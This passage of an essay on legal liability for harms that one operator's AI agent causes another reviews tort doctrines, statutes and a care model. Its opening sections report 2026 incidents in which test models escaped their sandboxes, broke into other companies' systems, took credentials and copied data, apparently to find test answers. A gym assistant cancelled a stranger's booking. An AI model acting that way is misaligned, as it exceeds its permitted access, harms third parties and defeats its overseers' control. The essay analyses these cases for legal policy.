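# Liability rules for harms that one operator's autonomous agent causes to another's

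## The parties, the harms and the possible rules

Liability rules settle who bears the cost when one party harms another, and AI agents have created a new kind of accident for them to cover. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as running code, spending money or moving a vehicle. Its operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work for its own purposes. When an agent damages somebody else's systems, property or money, the law can leave the loss with the harmed party or make someone else pay some or all of it. The prospect of paying also gives people a reason to prevent accidents. Sometimes the harmed party runs an agent too, and then either side might have prevented the loss. Accident law already covers similar situations with and without a second driver, since a driver can hit another car or a pedestrian.

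### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and, between 9 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to their test.

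Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly before OpenAI had connected the two events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open a company's services. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and did not yet know whose agent was responsible. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, begun replacing credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later finding that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

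In late August, OpenAI gave a fuller list of the damage in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its messaging platform and copied some private test data into a publicly readable dataset. They seem to have destroyed little. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the action. So the loss was mostly exposed secrets and a large cleanup bill.

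The agents affected other parties besides Hugging Face. They used accounts on four other services and took over an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI's agents had also harmed OpenAI itself in early July, when they overloaded an internal software service and knocked it out.

OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. It isolated the research model mainly responsible, helped Hugging Face investigate, and gave the platform's security team special access to its models for defence. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In the August account, OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May.

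Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was conciliatory. He saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he wanted OpenAI to provide a public record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for the platform's users to build defences with. He did not sue, but a public interest law group did, as Lotz (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

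Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's news. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. From one, they took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another was a security company that nobody had targeted. A model published a harmful software package, the company's scanner routinely picked it up, and the model got the company's credentials. The same package ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. In the third case, the model compromised a company's web application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

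Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and started notifying the victims four days later. The two it reached had noticed nothing. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment, and neither company had realised that the environment had open internet access. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a promise about engineering, and a court would not have to read it as an admission that Anthropic is liable for all the damages.

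Meta followed in early August with an incident that also involved Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the testing firm for giving its model internet access, and that Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. The victim remains unnamed. The Information reported that the model had altered the victim's internal environment, which would be worse than copying data. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson promised a full retrospective.

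### The cast and three running cases

Osmonbekov points out that all of these intrusions happened in the companies' own tests, not while a customer was using a product. That makes them slightly misleading as models for a liability rule. OpenAI was both the developer, meaning the company that builds the model or agent, and the operator. In ordinary use those are two different parties, and either can make the mistake that leads to the harm.

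An agent's operator and developer were already different parties in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute, as operator, was running its own test of a model developed by Anthropic and had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test.

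In the same month, a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant removed another customer from the list without the man's explicit approval. According to ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, the assistant could not undo the removal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. The operator was a private person with no special skill, whoever ran or supplied the booking system had arguably been careless, and the person who lost the place had done nothing to cause the loss.

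That last person is a bystander, meaning someone harmed who was not running an agent in the interaction and could do little to prevent the harm. A harmed operator had put its own agent into the interaction. Real cases can involve more parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task, all of whom might share responsibility for one accident. Three invented cases with fewer parties make the rules easier to compare.

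**The corrupted inventory.** Two rival wholesalers sometimes buy stock from each other. The first uses a purchasing agent, and the second uses an inventory agent that takes orders and keeps the stock records. The purchasing agent sends a batch of orders in an unusual format, and the inventory agent misreads them and overwrites its records. For a day, the second wholesaler sells goods it does not have and turns away customers for goods that are in stock. The first wholesaler could have restricted what its agent sends. The second could have made its agent check odd orders before acting on them and kept a better backup.

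A grocer's delivery robot and a pharmacy's delivery robot collide at a blind corner. Repairs cost $8,000 for the grocer's robot and $2,000 for the pharmacy's. Either operator could have set its robot to go more slowly.

**The pedestrian.** The same robots collide at the same corner at the same speed, but this time the grocer's robot falls on a woman walking past and breaks her wrist. Since the robots and their operators are the same, any reason for the law to treat her claim differently from the pharmacy's must lie in her position or in the kind of harm she suffered.

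### What can go wrong

Courts do not treat all losses alike, so the kind of harm matters. Physical damage, such as the dented robots and the more serious broken wrist, is the most familiar. Destroyed data is less familiar: the rival wholesaler's computers still work, but the records on them are now wrong and somebody has to reconstruct them. Copied data, which is most of what the 2026 intrusions produced, is even less familiar because the owner still has everything it had before. The owner's loss is the cost of replacing the exposed credentials and finding out what the intruder saw.

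Interrupted service means a system stops working for a while. Examples are the wholesaler's lost day of trading and the outage at OpenAI in early July, although OpenAI both caused and suffered that outage and so had nobody to claim from.

Some harms are purely financial, as when an agent pays the wrong account or a firm hires investigators after a break-in. Lawyers call a loss of money without injury to a person or damage to property "pure economic loss", and negligence law often does not compensate it. Much of the harm that software agents can do to each other's operators might fall into this category. Compensation may therefore depend on whether a court regards a corrupted stock record as damaged property.

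Bad bargains differ from the other harms. If the purchasing agent corrupts nothing and merely talks the inventory agent into selling a thousand crates at half price, the rival loses about as much as the first wholesaler gains, so the loss is largely a transfer. Nobody would want a rule that made every successful haggler pay damages. The case is different if the purchasing agent lied about who it was working for, and contract law has doctrines for fraud and mistake that accident law lacks. The lost place on the gym's waiting list was also a transfer, but the person who lost it had not agreed to any bargain.

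### The candidate rules

A core dispute, according to Axios, is whether companies should pay for whatever harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Strict liability makes the injurer pay even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Either rule can include a contributory negligence defence, which bars a careless victim from recovering anything. Comparative fault is gentler on careless victims and divides the loss in proportion to each side's fault. Another possible rule is no liability, which leaves victims to bear their own losses.

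The table gives the party that ends up bearing the victim's loss.

| Rule | Neither careless | Only injurer careless | Only victim careless | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Victim | Victim | Victim | Victim |
| Negligence | Victim | Injurer | Victim | Injurer |
| Negligence with contributory negligence defence | Victim | Injurer | Victim | Victim |
| Strict liability | Injurer | Injurer | Injurer | Injurer |
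| Strict liability with contributory negligence defence | Injurer | Injurer | Victim | Victim |
| Comparative fault (added to negligence) | Victim | Injurer | Victim | Divided by fault |

When only the injurer was careless, every rule except no liability gives the same result. The main differences are in the other columns. The "neither careless" column covers the residual loss, which is the loss from accidents that happen even though everyone took the required care. This category may be large for agents, since a careful operator's system can still behave in ways the operator didn't expect.

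The robot example shows what the table means in money. Each operator is both injurer and victim, so a court has to apply the rule twice, once to each repair bill. If neither operator was careless, under negligence the grocer bears its own $8,000 bill and the pharmacy its own $2,000 bill. Under strict liability each pays for the other's robot, so the pharmacy, whose robot had the cheaper damage, owes $8,000 and the grocer owes $2,000. That looks arbitrary, but it gives each operator a reason to think about what its robot might run into.

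If both operators are careless, the court might put 75% of the fault on the grocer. Under comparative fault, the grocer would then pay 75% of the pharmacy's $2,000 loss, or $1,500, and recover 25% of its own $8,000 loss, or $2,000. Of the $10,000 total, the grocer would bear $7,500 and the pharmacy $2,500, in proportion to their fault. The contributory negligence defence would instead bar both claims, so each operator would pay for its own repairs, however unequal their fault.

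The pedestrian owes the operators nothing that could be swapped or set off against her loss. If both operators were careful, she pays for her own wrist injury under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

### Does the victim's role matter?

A legislature could apply one row of the table to everybody, or use one row for harm between operators and another for harm to bystanders. The question is whether the harmed party's own role in the interaction should change the standard. A single rule would avoid arguments about each party's role, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that such arguments could get difficult.

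It is easy to argue that Hugging Face was a bystander. It had not agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents, did not know that the test existed, and stood to gain nothing from it. Blunt Rochester (2026), a United States senator who wrote to Meta about its own incident, described the victims of all three companies' models as third parties with no knowledge of the tests and no role in them.

But Hugging Face's business involves accepting datasets from strangers and processing them on its own machines, which is where the intrusion began. Its own AI flagged the break-in, and its analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It could also have lowered the risk somewhat beforehand. The improvements it listed afterwards included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been thinner. In the interview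 recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue argued that the world is safer when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. He also wanted the companies that create agents to be accountable for them. Both positions are reasonable, but the first makes the victim's precautions an important part of the solution, and some liability rules encourage such precautions much more than others.

How much the label matters depends on whether OpenAI was careless. There is evidence that it was. Besides the warning signs in May, OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. In its favour, OpenAI had tested the barrier around the models, and they got past it through flaws that nobody had known about. If a court found OpenAI careless and Hugging Face careful, OpenAI would pay under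 either negligence or strict liability. If it found both careful, Hugging Face would pay for the clean-up under negligence and OpenAI would pay under strict liability. Under a two-rule system, the court would then have to decide which rule applied.

It would be strange if Hugging Face lost a protection because it defended itself well, while the two organisations that never noticed Claude kept it. It would also be strange to treat a technology company with a security team like a woman with a broken wrist, or like its own customers, who relied on it for security and whose five datasets the agents opened.

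## Who answers for an agent's acts under present law

An agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a harmed operator cannot sue it and has to connect its acts to a person or company that can pay. American law offers four main ways to try: the other operator's own negligence, liability like an employer's for an employee, the developer's negligence, and product liability. All four work better for a woman with a broken wrist than for a wholesaler with ruined stock records, mostly because courts compensate injuries and property damage more readily than financial losses.

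### The operator's own negligence

To win a negligence claim, the harmed operator must prove that the other operator owed it a duty of care, took less care than the law requires and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that negligence law compensates. The pharmacy could probably prove all this after the collision at the blind corner. Anyone who sends a robot along a pavement has a duty to take care not to damage other people's property. The grocer's speed setting is evidence of how much care the grocer took, and the dent in the pharmacy's robot is property damage.

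The second wholesaler has a harder case. No one at the first wholesaler decided to send the badly formatted batch of orders. The second wholesaler must therefore show that people there were careless in deciding to run a purchasing agent, in choosing its permissions, or in how often they checked its output. If all those decisions were sensible, the claim fails. Even if the second wholesaler proves carelessness, a court might class its lost sales as pure economic loss and award nothing for them.

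There are also few precedents on who pays for the damage done by rogue agents or how much care companies owe, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The level of care required would be especially hard to decide for private operators. A court would ask what a reasonable gym customer would have done in the Australian man's place, and a reasonable customer might not expect a request for a better spot on a waiting list to make someone else lose theirs.

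### The agent as employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the harm an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee with care. Some scholars want to extend this rule to the users and developers of AI systems. The harmed operator would then have to show that the agent's act would have been a legal wrong if a person had done it, and that the act was part of the agent's work. It would not have to prove that the other operator had set up its agent carelessly.

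The first difficulty is that an employer's liability derives from the employee's. A careless van driver is personally liable, and the driver's employer becomes liable too. An autonomous agent cannot be liable for anything, so a court would have to treat it as a person when deciding whether it committed a wrong, but not when deciding who pays damages. The court would also need a standard for judging the agent's conduct, such as what a careful human clerk would have done.

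Vicarious liability also covers only acts within the scope of the job. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is sent to buy party supplies online and defrauds a third party in an unrelated exchange along the way. A court could plausibly treat a fraud closely related to the shopping as part of the job, but an unrelated one may fall outside it and leave the victim with no claim. The purchasing agent's faulty orders are easily within the scope of its job, which was to place orders. It is arguable whether the break-in at Hugging Face was within scope. OpenAI never wanted its agents on the internet, but an employer can be liable for acts it has forbidden, and the agents seem to have been looking for answers to the test OpenAI had set them.

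If a court treated an agent as an employee, it would be unclear whether the employer was the operator, who gives the agent its task, or the developer, who trained it and may still be able to monitor or update it. Employers are also not usually liable for the acts of independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. The more autonomous an agent is, the more it resembles a contractor, so a court that followed the analogy might excuse operators when their agents were hardest to predict.

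### The developer's negligence

Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Torts are civil wrongs, such as negligence and fraud, for which a victim can claim damages. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

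This test is demanding but broad. It can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, one that thieves steal because the company guarded it badly, or one that the company releases for anyone to download. It also fits the 2026 intrusions, which happened during internal tests. The evidence that OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in May would help a plaintiff show that the later break-in was foreseeable.

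A negligence claim is less promising when an ordinary customer was running the agent. The developer of the purchasing agent never saw the two wholesalers' systems, and it would argue that the first wholesaler configured the agent. The first wholesaler would answer that it relied on the developer's testing, and both might be right. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios she thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm.

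### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product to people who never bought it, so the harmed operator could in principle sue the maker of the other side's agent. Product liability also helps the plaintiff by placing part of the burden of proof on the defendant. Under a standard California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

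To bring a product liability claim, the plaintiff first has to persuade the court that the agent is a product. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and if it is a service, ordinary negligence governs it. The agent must also have been sold or distributed commercially. The companies behind the 2026 intrusions were testing models for their own purposes and had not sold those runs to anyone, so their victims would probably recover nothing under product liability.

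Ramakrishnan also objects to the word "design", because developers do not design most of a model's behaviour. They run an automated process of trial and error, then test the model to find out what the process has produced. If the purchasing agent has an undiscovered tendency to garble orders, the natural complaint is that the developer tested it too little, but a jury told to compare alternative designs may not focus on the testing. The same problem arises when a company fails to notice that a customer is misusing a sound model.

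Courts may also judge the product from its buyer's point of view. Some states ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expected, and a harmed outsider had no expectations about somebody else's software. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by someone hurt when a third party turned its fertiliser into a weapon. The plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A rival wholesaler could lose in the same way if the purchasing agent performed as its buyer expected.

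Some of these problems can be fixed, and Ramakrishnan accepts that extending product liability to AI models may be right on balance. A claim would still cover only injury and damage to property other than the product itself. A firm that lost only sales would need a contract with the agent's maker to recover, and it usually has none when the agent is a rival's.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

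The statute bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted alone, but it does not create a new claim. The second wholesaler must still prove that the first was negligent, or establish some other ground for liability. Defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A company can therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what its agent did, which may sound to a jury much like the barred argument.

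A bigger difficulty arises when several companies' systems work together. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a now common arrangement in which one agent receives a request, splits it up and passes the pieces to specialist agents from other companies. Suppose the purchasing agent picks a second company's formatting agent, which calls a third company's currency converter, and a mismatch between them causes the faulty batch of orders. No human chose that combination. Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence.

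Taken literally, the statute seems to take the defence away from all of them, since each one developed or used an AI system. But Srinivasan is right about what happens next. Each company can still blame the other two, and AB 316 contains no rule for choosing among them or dividing the bill. The older doctrines don't supply one either:

- Product law has rules for the maker of a component and the firm that assembles the finished product, but they assume that somebody chose the parts in advance.
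- Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the work, and the first wholesaler may not know that the other two agents exist.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but the victim needs evidence of what each contributed, and often nobody has recorded what passed between the agents.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose an allocation rule. They could let the victim claim the whole loss from any of the companies, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. The presumption would be simplest for victims, who usually dealt with the coordinating agent, but it might be hard on a developer whose agent made a reasonable choice of helper.

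### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in settling that software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Axios expects the directive to make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

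Article 5 of the EU Product Liability Directive gives the right to compensation to natural persons, not companies. An insurer or heir can take over a person's claim, but a company cannot bring one for its own loss. Article 6 covers death, personal injury and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. For data, any professional use rules out compensation. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

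The second wholesaler therefore cannot recover its losses under the directive. If it is a company, it cannot claim, and if it is a sole trader, its stock records are professional data, which the directive does not cover. The pharmacy cannot recover for its robot either. The pedestrian could claim against the manufacturer of the robot that fell on her without proving negligence, provided that a defect caused the fall. The EU has in effect adopted something close to a two-rule system, with strict liability for defects that hurt individuals and whatever national law provides for businesses. Which rule applies depends on whether the victim is a natural person or a company and on how the victim used the damaged property. Even a small firm that ran no agent and could not have prevented the harm has no claim under the directive.

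French courts generally compensate financial loss like any other loss if the claimant proves fault and causation, while German law ordinarily requires harm to a listed interest, such as health or property. The wholesaler's chances could therefore depend heavily on whether it trades in France or Germany.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove for companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, which left harmed businesses with the ordinary national rules on proof.

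### Money lost without damage

American negligence law has a similar gap. Courts recognise a general duty to take care not to injure people or damage their property, but they recognise a duty to take care to avoid causing financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The usual justification is that financial losses spread without natural limit. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles started leaking and continued for months, thousands of households moved out, and local shops lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the shops could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If the shops had been able to recover, the same argument would have worked for their suppliers, and for the suppliers' suppliers.

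Hugging Face's clean-up bill was a financial loss of this kind. Some courts might treat the second wholesaler's corrupted records as damaged property, but that would be harder with copied data. An operator with a $2,000 dent in its robot has a straightforward claim, while one that loses $2 million to a day's outage may have none. The difference has little to do with how careless the other side was or whether the victim could have protected itself. Bystanders may also have no claim if they suffered no injury or property damage, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

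The argument about spreading losses is also weaker when an agent breaks into one company's systems, because the victim is easy to identify and the clean-up bill is a fairly definite sum. It is much stronger against a claim by a shop that lost a day's sales because a supplier's website was down.

Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap the "remedial black-hole problem". In one of his examples, a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but the agent cannot be, and the developer committed no fraud. Negligence law usually bars recovery for purely financial loss, so unless an exception applies, the consumer cannot recover from the developer for its carelessness either.

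He proposes widening the developer's duty of care. Courts would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose acts would, if the agents were legal persons, break rules drawn from criminal law and the law of intentional torts such as fraud. A developer that carelessly released a fraudulent sales agent would then have to pay for the financial loss. He prefers this to making the developer vicariously liable. Liability would still depend on the developer's own conduct, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay. Courts could also recognise a duty to take care not to release models that violate clear safety expectations held by consumers or third parties.

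The proposal would help some harmed operators much more than others. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it, so Hugging Face would have a good argument for compensation if OpenAI was careless, assuming the court extended the duty from released agents to internal tests. The rival wholesaler would also benefit if the purchasing agent had lied about who it was working for. But the proposal would not help the wholesaler with its corrupted stock records, because a human clerk who sent orders in a confusing format would merely be clumsy, and the developer would owe no new duty to prevent that. The wholesaler's best argument would be that a trading partner clearly expects not to have its records overwritten.

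That limit seems defensible. The proposal covers conduct that everyone already regards as wrong, which keeps the number of new claims under control, and leaves ordinary commercial mishaps to contracts. But courts would have to decide what a model's behaviour amounts to in human terms. Fraud, for example, involves knowing that a statement is false, and lawyers could argue for a long time about what a sales agent knew.

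### Hacking law and Amazon v. Perplexity

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking law, already covers much of the loss that negligence law leaves out. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while a service is down. These categories closely match the losses from the 2026 intrusions.

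But Congress wrote the CFAA for human hackers. The law covers the harmed company's losses, but a violation requires some kind of intent or knowledge, which is difficult to attribute to an agent and often absent in the people behind it. OpenAI, for example, did not intend to access Hugging Face. The CFAA also expressly rules out civil suits for negligent software design, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer for building a careless agent. Negligence law does not require intent, but it may not cover the company's losses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do something we would punish a person for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He may well be right about purely financial losses.

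The most important ruling so far on one company's agent accessing another company's systems came under this statute. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued because the assistant was entering its customers' password-protected accounts. In March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, if a website prohibits AI agents from entering user accounts, continued access may be illegal even with the user's permission.

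On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Amazon's claim under California's hacking law was weak for the same reason and that the case went back to the district court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

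The decision makes it harder for a harmed operator to sue the developer under the hacking laws and suggests that the other operator is the one to consider suing. This helps little if that operator meant no harm. An operator that deliberately sent its agent somewhere it was not allowed to go would be a better defendant, but a shopper with permission to use their own Amazon account probably would not be.

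The ruling may not extend very far. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it only on the facts presented. In those facts, a user told the assistant what to do. The court emphasised, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user as well as instructions from Perplexity's servers. No user told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. Amazon was also complaining about unwanted visits, so the court did not have to decide who pays when an agent corrupts a database or stops a service.

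The public interest group's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may produce a ruling more relevant to liability between operators. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios. They might bring cases under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws, but such cases could end in penalties without settling what one operator owes another.

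### Lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration is relying heavily on this uncertain body of law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October a White House task force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences. Taken literally, this would require companies to pay even when they had been careful, but a task force's warning does not give a harmed wholesaler grounds to sue.

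The administration was less enthusiastic about liability in the spring. In its national AI framework, published on 20 March, it opposed holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability, The Fulcrum reports. The two positions are compatible if developers pay for agents that go wrong and operators pay for misuse. This division does not cover the ordinary case in which an operator uses an agent for a legitimate purpose but sets it up somewhat carelessly, and the agent then does something its developer should have caught in testing.

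Several members of Congress want to fill the gaps by statute. The most relevant bill is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the CFAA and create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents, with separate tests for operators and developers. Before the bill appeared, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. A Taiwanese press report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), suggests that the bill is tougher on developers than that. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to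 put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

The test for developers is essentially negligence, and it would reverse the CFAA's bar on claims about careless software design. It would also avoid the economic loss problem if victims could recover everything the CFAA already counts as loss. This would greatly help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would not address the corrupted inventory, because the purchasing agent was allowed to send orders and did not hack anyone.

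Other proposals are broader:

- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also urged strict liability for developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September, although he thinks existing tort law is flexible enough to do a good deal in the meantime.
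- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would settle the argument over whether AI is a product by applying product liability to AI systems. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee includes private plaintiffs among those who could sue developers.
- A separate Senate draft would create negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harms that include property damage, and covers companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that it would also override state AI regulation, which might put AB 316 at risk.

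Trahan has also worked with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, on a national framework that would limit some state AI laws. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the framework would preserve remedies, including product liability claims, under the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. Negligence suits would therefore remain available, and the economic loss rule would still apply.

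The CLAIM Act would matter most to bystanders, but it might also matter to businesses that run their own agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the Act as making it easier for "third parties" to sue AI developers. The pedestrian is clearly a third party. The second wholesaler also had no relationship with the company that built the purchasing agent, but it was running its own agent, which misread the orders. If the Act gave the wholesaler the same claim as the pedestrian, the purchasing agent's developer could have to pay for a loss that the wholesaler might have prevented with a better backup.

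## Care between two operators who can both prevent the harm

Either wholesaler could have prevented the damage to the stock records. Economists call this situation bilateral care, because both sides can lower the chance of an accident. The second wholesaler has little reason to keep backups under a rule that always entitles it to full compensation, and the first has little reason to watch its agent under a rule that never makes it pay.

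### The model

Suppose one operator spends *x* on care and the other spends *y*. An accident costs *L*, and its probability, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either operator spends more. The usual goal, which Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, adopts, is to make this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*L*

The sum is the cost of care on both sides plus the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If each extra dollar of care buys a little less safety than the one before, the sum is smallest when

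−(∂*p*/∂*x*)*L* = 1 and −(∂*p*/∂*y*)*L* = 1

Here ∂*p*/∂*x* is the change in the probability of an accident when *x* rises by a dollar. It is negative, hence the minus sign. Each operator should keep spending on care until the last dollar cuts the expected loss by one dollar. Beyond that point care costs more than it saves, so the best outcome still includes some accidents.

The right amount of care for one side usually depends on what the other side does. If the second wholesaler's inventory agent already rejects every odd order, the first wholesaler gains little safety by checking the format of its orders. A court deciding how careful one operator should have been therefore has to consider both operators. Courts rarely do this with algebra, but the American judge Learned Hand came close in 1947, when he held that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than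 the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

A small example adapted from Shavell's is enough to compare the rules. Each operator either takes care or does not. Amounts are in hundreds of dollars and cover one month in which two agents deal with each other. An accident costs 100, and care costs each operator 3.

| Who takes care | Chance of accident | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total cost |
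|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| One operator | 10% | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 6% | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Both operators should take care. When one is already careful, the other can spend 3 and save 4.

Other accidents need only one side to act. If either wholesaler could remove the risk entirely with a single format check, paying for two checks would be a waste. Only the wholesaler with the cheaper check should act, and plain strict liability works well if that wholesaler is the injurer. Shavell warns against applying that conclusion to accidents in which both sides should act.

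### When only one side can lose

In the corrupted inventory example, the first wholesaler is the buyer, the second is the seller, and only the seller's records are at risk. Each side picks the option that costs it less, given what the other does. The outcome is an equilibrium if neither could save money by changing only its own choice.

With no liability, the buyer pays for none of the loss, so it spends nothing on care. The seller bears the whole loss and takes care, because spending 3 lowers its expected loss from 15 to 10, for a total cost of 13.

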